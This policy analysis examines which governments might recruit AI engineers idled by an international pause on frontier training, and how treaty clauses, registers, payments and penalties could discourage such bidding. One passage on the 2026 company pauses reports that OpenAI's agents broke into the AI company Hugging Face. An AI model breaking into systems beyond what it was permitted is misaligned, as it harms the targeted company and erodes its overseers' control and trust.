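Matching the full pay of all 5,000 for one year would cost more than 17 times what the ISTC paid in research grants over its first two decades. Companies still earning money from their existing models could pay much of this, so governments would mainly need to cover people whose employers had failed or dismissed them.

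Idled AI engineers would cost more to retain than the Soviet scientists did, and they would also have better alternatives. The Soviet scientists faced poverty at home or a job in Iran or North Korea, and $22 a day was enough to make staying bearable. AI engineers would be comfortable at home, but they could get offers from countries such as China or the UAE, where many foreigners already choose to live and work. Those countries would be rich enough to raise their offers if retention payments went up, which the buyers of the 1990s could rarely do.

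## Which countries would bid during a pause?

A government that can outbid a retention payment still needs a reason to hire the engineers. It might need them for permitted work, such as hospital software. It might give them the same work mainly to keep a training team together until the pause ends, which can be called a standby bid. Or it might hire them for prohibited research. Only prohibited research would break a pause agreement outright, and only if the government had joined the agreement.

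### How a standby team would differ from ordinary hiring

An engineer on a standby team could do the same daily work as one hired only to write hospital software, so inspectors would have to look at how the government hired. A health ministry would want a few good engineers alongside doctors and people who understand medical records, whereas a government assembling a standby team would want people who had trained a large model together, and would pay them far more than the software was worth. It would probably also buy more chips than the software needed.

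Standby bids make the most sense in a short pause with a known end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that an agreement run for a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for resuming development. He warns that developers who expected a time limit to lapse could spend the end of the pause preparing for a larger effort. A government could likewise prepare by hiring engineers.

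At the illustrative price of $0.9 million a year for an engineer who moves abroad for permitted work, a team of 200 would cost $180 million a year, or $540 million over a three-year pause. A rich government might consider that cheap for an early start. Over twenty years the team would cost $3.6 billion, and by then many of the engineers would have retired or forgotten much of what made them valuable. A government that expected a pause to last for decades would have little reason to keep a team ready.

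A standby team would also shorten a breakout. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its governing council limit chip production so that no state can stockpile enough chips to restart quickly, but its articles on research do not limit how many former frontier engineers one state may employ. Finke suggests a state give four months' notice before withdrawing, because the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build. A state that already had the chips for permitted work and a standby team could start training on the day its notice expired.

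### What happened to staff during the 2026 pauses

Pauses that companies chose on their own are the closest thing to a test. OpenAI stopped training its newest models in September 2026, its second pause in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. The first followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

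Some people left AI companies, but apparently not for lack of work. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September because he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of mishandling confidential information (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*). Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni denies leaking intellectual property, and OpenAI denies that the firings had to do with raising safety concerns. A state planning a breakout would have little use for someone who resigned for Coxon's reason, but a government body that tests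 models for safety might want any of the four.

A limited search of the news found no report of a government approaching staff at either company because of these pauses. This is only weak evidence that none did, because the search could have missed reports and a private headhunter working for a program like Qiming would try to avoid publicity. The pauses also gave staff little reason to leave, since they were short and covered only part of each company's work, and staff presumably kept their salaries and shares.

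Britain's bid for Anthropic is the clearest case of a government courting an AI company in trouble at home, though the trouble was not a pause. In early 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance in the United States or for autonomous weapons. British officials then drew up proposals to attract the company, including a larger London office and a second stock listing there, according to The Straits Times' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT reports*. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that the prime minister's office supported the plan and that London's mayor wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, inviting the company to the city. Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain.

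Anthropic expanded in London later that month (The National, *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*, 2026), but it may have planned to do so anyway. The British officials approached the employer instead of individual engineers, which would have brought in people who already worked together. Britain's Global Talent Taskforce can do something similar, since it also helps whole research teams and companies with visas and relocation, according to the South Korean reporter 이.

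A second episode idled some engineers because of their citizenship. On 12 June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered the company's own foreign staff in the United States (Homeland Security News Wire, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, 2026). A second letter, on 26 June, exempted those employees for Mythos 5 only (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, 2026), and the department lifted the controls four days later. Again, there is no known report of another government trying to hire the people affected, but two weeks was probably too short for most of them to consider moving.

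Officials in the Trump administration had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. Such a rule would leave engineers from India, China and Britain idle while their American colleagues kept working. The foreign engineers' home governments would then know whom to approach and could offer them work that no agreement prohibited.

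American immigration rules are already prompting calls for other countries to recruit foreign workers in the US. In October the Labor Department suspended eight employers, including Microsoft, from the first step in sponsoring a worker for permanent residence. Indian Link's *US shuts door on Indian tech talent. Will Australia open one?* urges Australia to reach the affected workers through its consulates and the Indian diaspora. The article is one writer's opinion. Most of the eight employers are IT services firms, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them.

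### Twelve possible bidders

The ratings below are judgements, and they are least certain for South Korea, Japan, India, Israel and Russia. The treaty column assumes an agreement between NATO's members and China, the case Finke analyzes.

| Country | Motive | Money | Chips | Treaty status | Ties to the engineers | Most likely bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Catch up with American companies | High | Many, but US rules restrict the best | Party | Strong, through Chinese graduates | Standby |
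| UAE | Build a national AI industry | High | Many, under US licence | Non-party | Moderate | Standby |
| Saudi Arabia | Build a national AI industry | High | Many, under US licence | Non-party | Weak | Permitted work |
| UK | Depend less on American models | Medium | Few in state hands | Party | Strong, through London offices | Permitted work |
| Canada | Strengthen universities and companies | Medium | Modest | Party | Moderate | Permitted work |
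| France | Support its own AI companies | Medium | Growing | Party | Moderate | Permitted work |
| Singapore | Attract companies and skilled people | High | Modest | Non-party | Moderate | Permitted work |
| South Korea | Build national models | Medium | Many on order | Non-party | Moderate | Standby |
| Japan | Build national models | High | Many | Non-party | Weak | Permitted work |
| India | Build national models, bring people home | Medium | Moderate, shared widely | Non-party | Strong, through the diaspora | Permitted work |
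| Israel | Military advantage | Medium | Modest | Non-party | Moderate | Standby |
| Russia | Military rivalry | Limited by war | Few, under sanctions | Non-party | Weak | Prohibited research |

**China's** interest in foreign engineers would depend on whether it joined the agreement. Its companies would be the strongest bidders if it stayed outside, but would have less need of foreign engineers if it joined. As a member, the government would also help run the agreement, at least under the draft by Scher and colleagues, and would lose a great deal if it were caught cheating. It could still bring Chinese engineers home from California for permitted work, which would cost little, break no rule and leave China better placed when the pause ended.

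**The UAE** has the money and the chips. If it stayed out of the agreement, it would be free to host prohibited research, but it depends on American chip licences and would probably not risk them to train one forbidden model. It could keep a team in reserve without risking the licences, and could offer to join the agreement in exchange for more chips. Saudi Arabia has similar chips but fewer ties to the frontier companies, so it would probably have to pay more for the same people.

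**Britain** has a strong motive to recruit frontier AI engineers, because it can easily lose access to American models, and it has experience of hiring from the companies that make them. In June its government asked Washington to exempt it from the restrictions on Anthropic's models, and the answer was "zero chance" (Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on American companies for access to the unreleased models it tests. In October the UK's AI minister said that this access would continue after a White House hold (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

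Britain has little computing power to offer frontier AI engineers. The £40 million state-backed AI laboratory that City AM describes would cost less than the first year's pay of 50 engineers at $1.3 million each. The country's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 chips, roughly twice as many as Saudi Arabia's KAUST. Britain would be better placed to offer work on safety testing, which needs fewer chips.

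**South Korea** is a possible bidder even though it has no frontier company. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 advanced chips to the South Korean government and large Korean companies, and the government funds several teams to build national models. A standby team there would have both chips and employers able to use its skills. But South Korea depends on American military protection and would probably sign any agreement that Washington supported. Japan is in a similar position, although the language and the much lower pay at most Japanese companies would make hiring harder.

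Scher and colleagues cite **India and Israel**, which never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a warning about states outside an agreement. India objected that the treaty let five states keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. A pause run by the United States and China, the two countries with the best models, would invite the same complaint. India also has a huge number of engineers abroad, many on visas that tie them to one American employer. But its government shares about 38,000 subsidized chips among many start-ups and universities, and Indian pay is far below what frontier companies offer. India would therefore probably attract people who already wanted to go home, mostly for permitted work.

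Israel is a smaller bidder with a stronger security motive. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has an office in Tel Aviv, so some frontier AI engineers already live there. Israel relies on American weapons and diplomatic support, which would discourage it from openly defying a pause. It might instead keep a standby team inside a defense company and say nothing about the team's purpose, much as it already refuses to confirm or deny having nuclear weapons.

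**Russia** is the only country in the table whose most likely bid is prohibited research, mainly because it has little else to offer. Sanctions restrict its access to chips, and its government estimates that about 100,000 IT workers left in 2022. Few engineers in California would choose to move there while the war in Ukraine continues. Russia might recruit a handful of people with personal ties to the country, but it would probably find it easier to steal a model than to build a team.

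Canada and France would be parties to most plausible agreements and could use their existing research chairs and visas to hire openly for permitted work. French AI companies such as Mistral might keep their own teams on standby. Singapore would be more useful as a place for foreign companies to employ people, since American and Chinese AI companies both have staff there.

### How the list changes with the agreement

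Who bids depends most on which countries have stopped. The next table gives judgements about three cases.

| Purpose of the bid | The United States stops alone | NATO states and China stop | Nearly all states stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | UK, Canada, France, Singapore, India | The same, plus Japan and Saudi Arabia | Almost every country with a recruitment program |
| Standby team | Few, because others can train now | China, UAE, South Korea, Israel | China, UAE, South Korea, UK |
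| Research banned where the pause applies | China first, then the UK, France and the UAE, lawfully | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Israel or Russia | Russia or another state, in secret |

Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months. Chinese companies could therefore overtake American ones without hiring anybody, so the idled American engineers would be more valuable to them after that. They would then have to plan training runs larger than any their own staff had attempted, and some of the Americans would already have worked at that scale.

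By a rough calculation, a pause might send about 50 experienced engineers from American companies to Chinese institutions in its first year. American companies employ perhaps 4,000 of the roughly 5,000 technical staff whom Scher and colleagues estimate. If 15% of them have a degree from a Chinese university, the reported share among GPT-5's contributors, about 600 have strong ties to China. Ten of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang tracked moved to Chinese institutions over six years. At that rate, about ten of the 600 would leave in a normal year. The estimate of 50 assumes that a pause would make departures five times as common, which is a guess. Fifty engineers would be a quarter of the team that DeepSeek credited on its V3 model.

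If only the United States paused, other governments could also offer frontier work without breaking any agreement. Britain would have an unusual advantage if the American rules covered only training done in the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI plans to make the city its largest research center outside the United States, according to City AM. Their engineers could move there without changing employers. If the rules covered American companies wherever they trained, Britain would need new employers and far more chips. Scher and colleagues guess that the closest developer outside the United States and China is a couple of years behind, so hiring these engineers could save that developer more time than it would save a Chinese one.

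If the NATO states and China paused training, eight of the twelve countries in the table would be outside the agreement. Finke chose this case because it is pessimistic, and he thinks it more likely that every state able to host frontier development would sign. His version of the agreement limits only the computing power used for training. Engineers who invent better training methods could keep working at home, so those left idle would mostly be specialists in very large training runs. They would be most useful to countries outside the agreement that already had many chips.

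The proposal by Scher and colleagues would make this harder by barring chip sales to countries outside the agreement in almost all cases. But the chip supply depends on countries outside NATO. South Korean companies make most of the specialized memory that AI chips use, and Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. The parties could hardly control the trade without them, so they would have strong reasons to bring South Korea, Taiwan and Japan into the agreement early. That would leave the Gulf states, Israel, India, Singapore and Russia as the main possible hosts for research banned elsewhere.

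Some of these states might hire engineers to get a better deal. The council in Scher and colleagues' draft could later admit states with particular leverage over AI development, and a country with a few hundred frontier AI engineers and a large data center would have more leverage than one with only the data center. The tactic could backfire. Finke thinks that a non-party close to overtaking the signatories would be a likely reason for them to withdraw, so a very visible hiring campaign in Abu Dhabi could end the pause. As a judgement, there is about a one-in-four chance that within two years a non-party using idled engineers would train a model better than any from before the pause, most likely in the UAE.

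If nearly all states joined the pause, most bidding would be for permitted work, and the United States would be a major bidder for its own engineers. In October 2026 the White House announced $2.4 billion in commitments from technology companies for scientific research with AI, including $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million from Anthropic (The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge*). Much of this is software and computing credits, not salaries, but it would still give idled engineers useful work at national laboratories and a chance to stay near the companies that might rehire them.

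A secret project would be limited mainly by how many chips it could hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data center with about 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. By their figures, 1,000 hidden chips could reach the draft's training ceiling in about 12 days. A run a hundred times larger, roughly the scale of the biggest runs of 2025, would take more than three years on the same chips. The government running the project would therefore want a few engineers who could get more out of limited computing power, more than it would want a large team used to enormous clusters.

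The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, so there is a precedent for a secret project of this kind. The chance that some party would secretly employ ten or more frontier AI engineers on prohibited research in the first two years of a near-universal agreement is perhaps one in ten, though this is a judgement. The chance would probably rise in later years, as governments became less sure that the others were complying and recruiters had more time to find engineers who were bored or short of money.

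## Could a treaty discourage the bidding?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban most of the work that a state planning a breakout would hire engineers to do, but none of its fifteen articles covers recruitment. A party could send officials to San Francisco in the first week of a pause and hire 200 idled engineers for permitted work without breaking its rules.

### The draft agreement's rules about people

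Article VIII, on research, comes closest to discouraging the bidding for engineers. Its fourth paragraph forbids parties to assist, encourage or share prohibited research, for example by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying controlled tools or chips. The ban also covers remote work. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and they hold all three governments responsible.

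The ban depends on what the engineer does. Someone who writes hospital software is not assisting prohibited research, whoever pays the salary. Article II of the draft treats any unauthorized training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which avoids arguments about intentions. The draft has no similar presumption about people, so a ministry could employ a complete training team whose members would count as ordinary programmers until they began prohibited research.

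Article IX would at least let other governments notice a recruited team. Each party would need an agency that knows which researchers work near the banned areas, explains the boundaries to them and penalizes violations. The international technical body could arrange for American and Chinese officials to interview former researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. If 40 people from one company's training group took jobs at the same ministry within three months, inspectors would probably find out. They could ask questions, but the treaty would not prohibit the hiring.

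Article X could even help a recruiter. It requires parties to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel documents, and it cancels any contract terms that would stop them from reporting a violation. Scher and colleagues cite American precedents, including a 1992 law that gave up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. The draft does not stop a government from granting an engineer asylum as a whistleblower and then offering the engineer a job.

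The withdrawal rules do more to discourage a standby bid. A state leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that year it would have to hand over or disable every chip cluster larger than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it complied, its standby team would have nothing to train on when the notice expired. But a government that had decided to race would be the least likely to comply, and Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

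### Bans on assistance in the weapons treaties

Article VIII resembles clauses in three weapons treaties. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to acquire nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses almost the same words and applies them to every party. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes furthest, barring parties from helping anyone, including a private person, to do what the treaty forbids, and requiring each party to apply its criminal law to its own citizens abroad. A chemist who made nerve gas for a foreign government could therefore face trial at home, even if that government had never joined the treaty.

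None of the three restricts hiring for peaceful work, and each encourages scientific exchange for peaceful purposes. A state can exploit this. The foreign weapons expert who reportedly helped Iran with detonation technology was ostensibly there to help build a facility for making tiny diamonds with explosives, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That work was lawful and used much of the same knowledge. An idled engineer could similarly help a secret project while officially employed to train weather models.

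| Instrument | What it restrains | Legally binding? | Hiring experts for peaceful or permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear-weapon states helping others to get nuclear weapons | Yes | Allowed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Helping others to get biological weapons | Yes | Allowed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Helping anyone to do what it bans | Yes, with criminal law for citizens abroad | Allowed |
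| Draft agreement, Article VIII | Helping with prohibited research | Yes, if states adopted it | Allowed |
| WHO code on health workers | Active recruitment from countries with critical shortages | No | Discouraged, unless the two governments have an agreement |

### The WHO code on health workers

International rules about recruitment itself are rare. Article 179 of the Treaty of Versailles was one, and the main modern example concerns health workers. In 2004 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for a code because rich countries were hiring health workers from countries that had too few. They adopted the Global Code of Practice on the International Recruitment of Health Personnel in May 2010.

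Under the code on health worker recruitment, governments should discourage active recruitment from developing countries with critical shortages. The Center for Global Development's *Amendments to the Code Regulating Health Worker Mobility Were Adopted* counts 55 such countries, mostly in Africa. Recruitment from them is still acceptable if the two governments have an agreement under which the destination country gives money and technical help to the source country's health system. Nurses may also apply abroad on their own.

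Governments agreed to make WHO's code on the international recruitment of health workers voluntary after hard bargaining. According to WHO, an earlier text asked countries to "abstain" from active recruitment, with an exception. Taylor and Dhillon, who describe the negotiations, stress what non-binding instruments can contribute to global health.

Evidence of the code's effect is weak, because much of it comes from governments' reports on themselves, which they submit every three years. WHO presented the fifth round in January 2025. In 2013, Edge and Hoffman published a survey of 42 officials and other informed people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Nearly all of them said the code had changed nothing in their own work, but the survey was early and small. A stronger test would compare emigration from countries just above and just below the cut-off for a critical shortage.

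Britain's experience shows one reason the effect on migration may be small. The government tells employers not to actively recruit from a list of countries, based on the code, that includes Nigeria. Thousands of Nigerian nurses still joined the British register in the early 2020s, many presumably by applying directly, which the rules allow. A similar rule for AI would do little to stop an engineer who already wanted to move.

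The code has also discouraged some recruitment that it permits. The Center for Global Development says that many people misread it as a ban on all hiring from the 55 countries. Worried employers and governments avoid recruiting from Ghana, for example, where trained nurses cannot find enough work and are in effect "blocked" from jobs abroad. The center favors more legal migration, so it has a reason to emphasize such cases. But if it is right, the code did change behavior, and it harmed some health workers.

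An expert group that WHO appointed to review the code found progress on data, migrants' rights and national recruitment policies, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update* (2026). The group was less positive about money. Global Health Partnerships' *GHP celebrates milestone as WHO updates Global Code on health worker recruitment* (2026) reports that rich destination countries were saving large sums on training but had not delivered the investment they had promised to source countries.

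Health Policy Watch's *Countries Call for Enforcement of Code on International Recruitment of Health Workers* reports that several governments asked for enforcement clauses in 2025, but the revision that member states approved in May 2026, the first in sixteen years, kept the code voluntary. WHO's *Key publications* page lists five new provisions, which extend the code to care workers, confirm that it applies in emergencies and encourage destination countries to invest in the source countries' health workforce. The World Health Professions Alliance's *WHPA statement, led by FIP* (2026) warned that the changes would not be enough "to stem the growing tide of active recruitment". The United States, a major employer of foreign nurses, was absent from that year's assembly for the first time, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*.

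A rule for AI engineers would have two advantages over the WHO code on recruiting health workers. It would cover a few thousand people instead of millions, so officials could check individual hires. The states with the most engineers to lose would also be powerful. Ghana and Nigeria can't easily punish Britain for hiring their nurses, but the United States and China would run the council that governs the pause.

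### A clause on recruitment

The parties could add a recruitment clause to the draft agreement without renegotiating it. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, which at first means the United States and China. A workable clause might read as follows.

1. A *listed engineer* is someone who worked on a training run above 10^25 FLOP in the past five years. The technical body keeps the list and does not publish it.
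2. *Active recruitment* means an approach to a particular listed engineer abroad, who has not applied first, by a government or by anyone it owns, pays or instructs.
3. No party actively recruits a listed engineer who lives in another party's territory, unless that party's government agrees.
4. Each party publishes a register of its talent-recruitment programs, with their budgets, conditions and sponsors.
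5. When a listed engineer from another party starts work for an employer in its territory, a party tells the technical body within 30 days who the employer is and what the work is. An employer with more than ten such engineers accepts an auditor.
6. Visas, grants and jobs that are open to anyone who meets published conditions do not count as active recruitment. No party stops an engineer from applying for them or from leaving.
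7. The parties pay into a shared fund for retention payments to listed engineers who have lost their jobs.
8. A party that breaks these rules loses new chip deliveries, and after repeated violations it surrenders some of the chips it has.

These rules would exempt China's K visa, Canada's open work permits and Singapore's ONE Pass, because the applicant starts the process. Britain's taskforce would have to change, because its account managers look after a portfolio of named people. A headhunter whom a Chinese city rewarded for filling Qiming places would count as actively recruiting for the state, but Allen Sun would not, because he planned his trip to Menlo Park for private technology companies. The fifth rule would partly close that gap, because an employer's new engineers would appear in a notice however the employer had found them.

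A government's own citizens are a harder case. As written, the third rule would stop China, India and Britain from inviting their own citizens in California to come home, and few governments would accept that. Exempting a state's own citizens would let China keep its strongest source of recruits, although many of the roughly 600 engineers with close ties to China have presumably become Americans and would fall outside the exemption. The exemption is probably worth the loss if the notice rule still applies, because China might then sign a treaty that keeps the register and the notices.

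The register would cost little and could start before any pause. It would help because other governments have had to learn about Qiming, for example, from headhunters' advertisements and anonymous sources. A party could leave a secret program off the register, but a leaked contract from that program would then prove a violation, whereas at present it proves nothing unlawful.

The notices matter most for standby bids. A health ministry with three listed engineers on its payroll would attract no interest. A ministry with 60, most of them from the same two companies, would have to accept an auditor, who could check whether they were writing hospital software or were just being kept together as a team. The auditor would make it much harder to secretly move the team to prohibited research, but would not end the standby bid.

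The fund could be modest if companies kept paying most of their staff. If one in ten of the 5,000 technical staff lost their jobs, paying them $0.5 million each would cost $250 million a year. Under the draft, only members of the Executive Council pay for the regular budget, so the United States and China would cover it alone. This would be fair at first, since their companies employ nearly all the people concerned. The payments would make engineers more expensive for every bidder, including states that had not joined the treaty.

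### When would two states hold back?

Two states must each decide whether to recruit the other's idled engineers. If only one hires, it gains 3, in arbitrary units, and the other loses 4. If both hire, each gains 3 and loses 4, for a net loss of 1. If both refrain, nothing changes. The loss is larger than the gain because an engineer is worth a little less away from former colleagues and because the state that loses people also has to worry about a breakout.

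| | B refrains | B hires |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A 0, B 0 | A −4, B 3 |
| **A hires** | A 3, B −4 | A −1, B −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 3 by hiring and 0 by refraining. If B hires, A gets −1 by hiring and −4 by refraining. Hiring leaves A 3 better off in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore hire and end up worse off than if they had both refrained, which is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to refrain does not change this, because each state would still do better by breaking it.

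A penalty can discourage forbidden hiring. If the technical body detects the hiring with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, hiring lowers a state's payoff by an average of *p* × *F*. The state will refrain only if *p* × *F* is greater than its net gain of 3 from hiring. The penalty must exceed about 3.3 if the chance of detection is 90%, 6 if it is 50%, 12 if it is 25%, and 30 if it is 10%.

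These figures are less alarming when converted to money. Suppose hiring a team is worth $300 million to a state. The 35,000 chips that G42 or Humain may buy would cost about $1.75 billion, so the threat of losing them would outweigh the gain if the chance of detection were above about 17%. Taking away chips is a convenient penalty because the draft already lets the council demand that a violator give up hardware.

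But the council could not impose that penalty on the United States or China, the two countries whose hiring matters most under the agreement, because it acts by consensus and either could block a decision against itself. Finke assumes something similar in his scenario, where the great powers comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. The United States and China would be restrained by each other's responses.

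That response can work if the game repeats. Suppose each state refrains until it catches the other hiring, and from then on both hire every year. A cheat gains 3 a year until the other side notices, and afterwards loses 1 a year. If *s* is the chance that the agreement survives from one year to the next, the expected number of later years is *s*/(1 − *s*). Holding back is then the better choice if

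*p* × *s*/(1 − *s*) > 3.

If detection is certain, the agreement needs a better than 75% chance of surviving each year. If that chance is 90%, *s*/(1 − *s*) is 9, and the probability of detection has to be above one in three. At 95%, a probability of one in six is about enough. This calculation overstates the deterrent, because it assumes that there are as many engineers worth hiring in year eight as in year one. In practice a state could hire most of the people it wanted in the first two years, and the threat of later retaliation would then do little to deter it.

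The threat of retaliation discourages bidding less when the pause has a fixed end. In the final year neither state has to fear later retaliation, so both hire. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Such a pause would need an outside penalty, such as the loss of chips.

China also has less to lose from the bidding, because most of the engineers work for American companies. Suppose that China still gains 3 by hiring but loses only 1 when the United States hires its people. China then gains 2 overall when both hire and 0 when both refrain, so it would not sign a recruitment clause unless the United States offered it something worth more than 2. Article VI of the draft agreement contains a suitable offer, a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between parties. That would probably be worth more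 than a few dozen engineers to a country that cannot freely buy the best American chips.

Two of the clause's other provisions, retention payments and compensation, reduce the gain from recruiting instead of raising the penalty. If retention payments cut the gain from 3 to 1, the penalty would have to exceed only 4, instead of 12, at a 25% chance of detection. If a hiring state had to compensate the home state for its full loss of 4, it would hire only people worth more than that to it, and the home state would have no reason to object. The WHO code's agreements between governments work the same way, but the money has been hard to collect, so an AI version should require payment before the engineer starts work.

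### States outside the agreement

The clause would not bind a non-party, and the threat of retaliation would not deter one either. The UAE has few frontier AI engineers for others to hire away, so it could gain 3 without risking the loss of 4. The main way to influence a non-party is through its access to chips.

Article VI of the draft sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties, and requires authorization for sales of other advanced chips. Non-parties could still rent chips in the parties' monitored data centers and use existing AI models, but the parties could withdraw access to both. Losing that access could hurt India more than losing chip deliveries, because its companies use American models and rent much of their computing power.

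The threat of denying chips would work best against states still waiting for deliveries when the pause began. A non-party that already had 35,000 chips could train a model at the scale of the largest runs of 2025 in about a month. Denial would stop it from replacing or adding to those chips, but AI chips last for several years. The United States could use the threat before any treaty existed, by adding conditions to the licences of G42 and Humain that require them to report each listed engineer they hire and ban them from active recruitment.

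The lever is weakest against Russia, because sanctions already restrict its chip supply and denial threatens it with little that it has not lost.

Parties could also regulate their own citizens instead of the host state, as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention do. A 2006 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to stop its nationals from giving North Korea technical help with its nuclear and missile programs. After the United States in October 2022 restricted help with making advanced chips in China, several equipment companies withdrew American staff within days. A similar law would make it a crime for an American or British engineer to do prohibited research in Abu Dhabi. It would not affect an Indian citizen who had worked in California and then joined a laboratory in Bengaluru, if India had stayed outside the agreement.

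Article I of the draft requires each party to help, or at least not obstruct, other parties' reasonable efforts to prevent superintelligence research in non-party states, which gives such measures some support. Paying an engineer not to go would surely count as a reasonable effort. Offering a non-party more chips in return for joining probably has a better chance than any of these threats, especially with Gulf governments that want a lasting AI industry more than one forbidden model.

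### The right to leave

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A government may restrict this right by law to protect national security, but only as far as necessary. In 1999 the committee that oversees the covenant said a state could not stop people from leaving merely because they held state secrets. A general exit ban on idled engineers would therefore be hard to defend in the United States or Britain, which have ratified the covenant. China has signed but not ratified it, and its new rules already let officials stop some people from leaving.

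The clause avoids most of this problem because it restrains recruiting governments rather than engineers who want to leave. An engineer in Seattle could still answer an advertisement from a laboratory in Seoul, apply for a visa and go. The WHO code takes the same approach and states that it does not limit health workers' freedom to migrate.

A rule against active recruitment can still go wrong, as Ghana's nurses show. An employer who is unsure whether an application counts as active recruitment may reject everyone on the list to be safe. It would help if the treaty explicitly stated the right to apply and leave, and if a technical body answered employers' questions within a few days. Some employers would still be too cautious, which would mainly hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Exit bans would do far more harm, and they would give engineers a strong reason to leave before the treaty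 took effect.

### Harm to honest careers

A list of people whose jobs a foreign body tracks would also affect those who stay in permitted work. A hospital might prefer an applicant it could hire without a notice or an auditor. Engineers of Chinese descent would have particular reason to worry, because the China Initiative prosecuted some scientists who had disclosed too little on a form.

Several features of the clause limit the damage. The notice comes after the hire, so no official has to approve the hire, and the list is not public. The 10^25 FLOP threshold excludes most people who merely use or maintain AI models. The auditor goes only to employers with more than ten listed engineers, and very few hospitals would have that many. Employers, not engineers, would face questions about a missing notice.

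The five-year limit is a compromise. If nobody trained large models during the pause, the list would shrink each year and be empty after five. But someone who last worked on a frontier run six years earlier might still be valuable to a breakout. A longer limit would protect the agreement better, though it would be worse for the people on the list. The draft's review conference, which meets every three years, could decide whether to extend the limit after reviewing the notices.

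Engineers may still find the arrangement unfair, since the pause has already taken away their work. This is the best argument for making the fund generous, and for paying listed engineers who can find only poorly paid permitted work as well as those with no job.

### Secret hiring

A government that ignored the clause would not register its program or send notices. Scher's suggestions for finding such a project include financial intelligence on hiring, interviews with researchers, searches under international warrants, and rewards for whistleblowers. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

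A reward on that scale could exceed the recruiter's offer. If the penalty for secret recruitment were $100 million, an engineer who reported it could receive at least $10 million, more than four times the $2.3 million that a prohibited job would have to pay under criminal penalties. The recruiter also has to approach many more people than it hires. If one in four accepts and each person approached has a 1% chance of reporting the offer, hiring 50 engineers takes 200 approaches, and the chance of at least one report is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). Hiring ten takes 40 approaches, and the chance is about 33%.

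The 1% is a guess, and a careful recruiter would start with friends and relatives, who are less likely to talk. But the calculation suggests that a clause like this could deter a state from secretly assembling a large team, and would be unlikely to deter it from hiring a handful of people. If a team of 50 engineers were worth 1 and a team of ten were worth 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed about 3.5 to deter hiring the large team and 4.5 to deter hiring the small one.

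Scher also proposes sting operations, in which inspectors pose as recruiters for a covert project. Besides catching people, stings would make engineers who knew about them hesitate over real offers, and real recruiters would have to spend time and money proving that they represented a foreign government. But stings can entrap people who would never have looked for such work. Inspectors should use them only for offers of plainly prohibited research, not to test whether an unemployed engineer would accept a job abroad.

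Small amounts of help, such as an hour a week of video advice to a foreign team, would be the hardest to detect. Article VIII would forbid the advice if it concerned prohibited research, but no new employer, visa or notice would draw attention to it. Payments might reveal it, or a member of the foreign team might report it. For a state that already had capable engineers and enough hidden chips, a few conversations about which ideas had failed at scale might be more useful than a dozen recruits.
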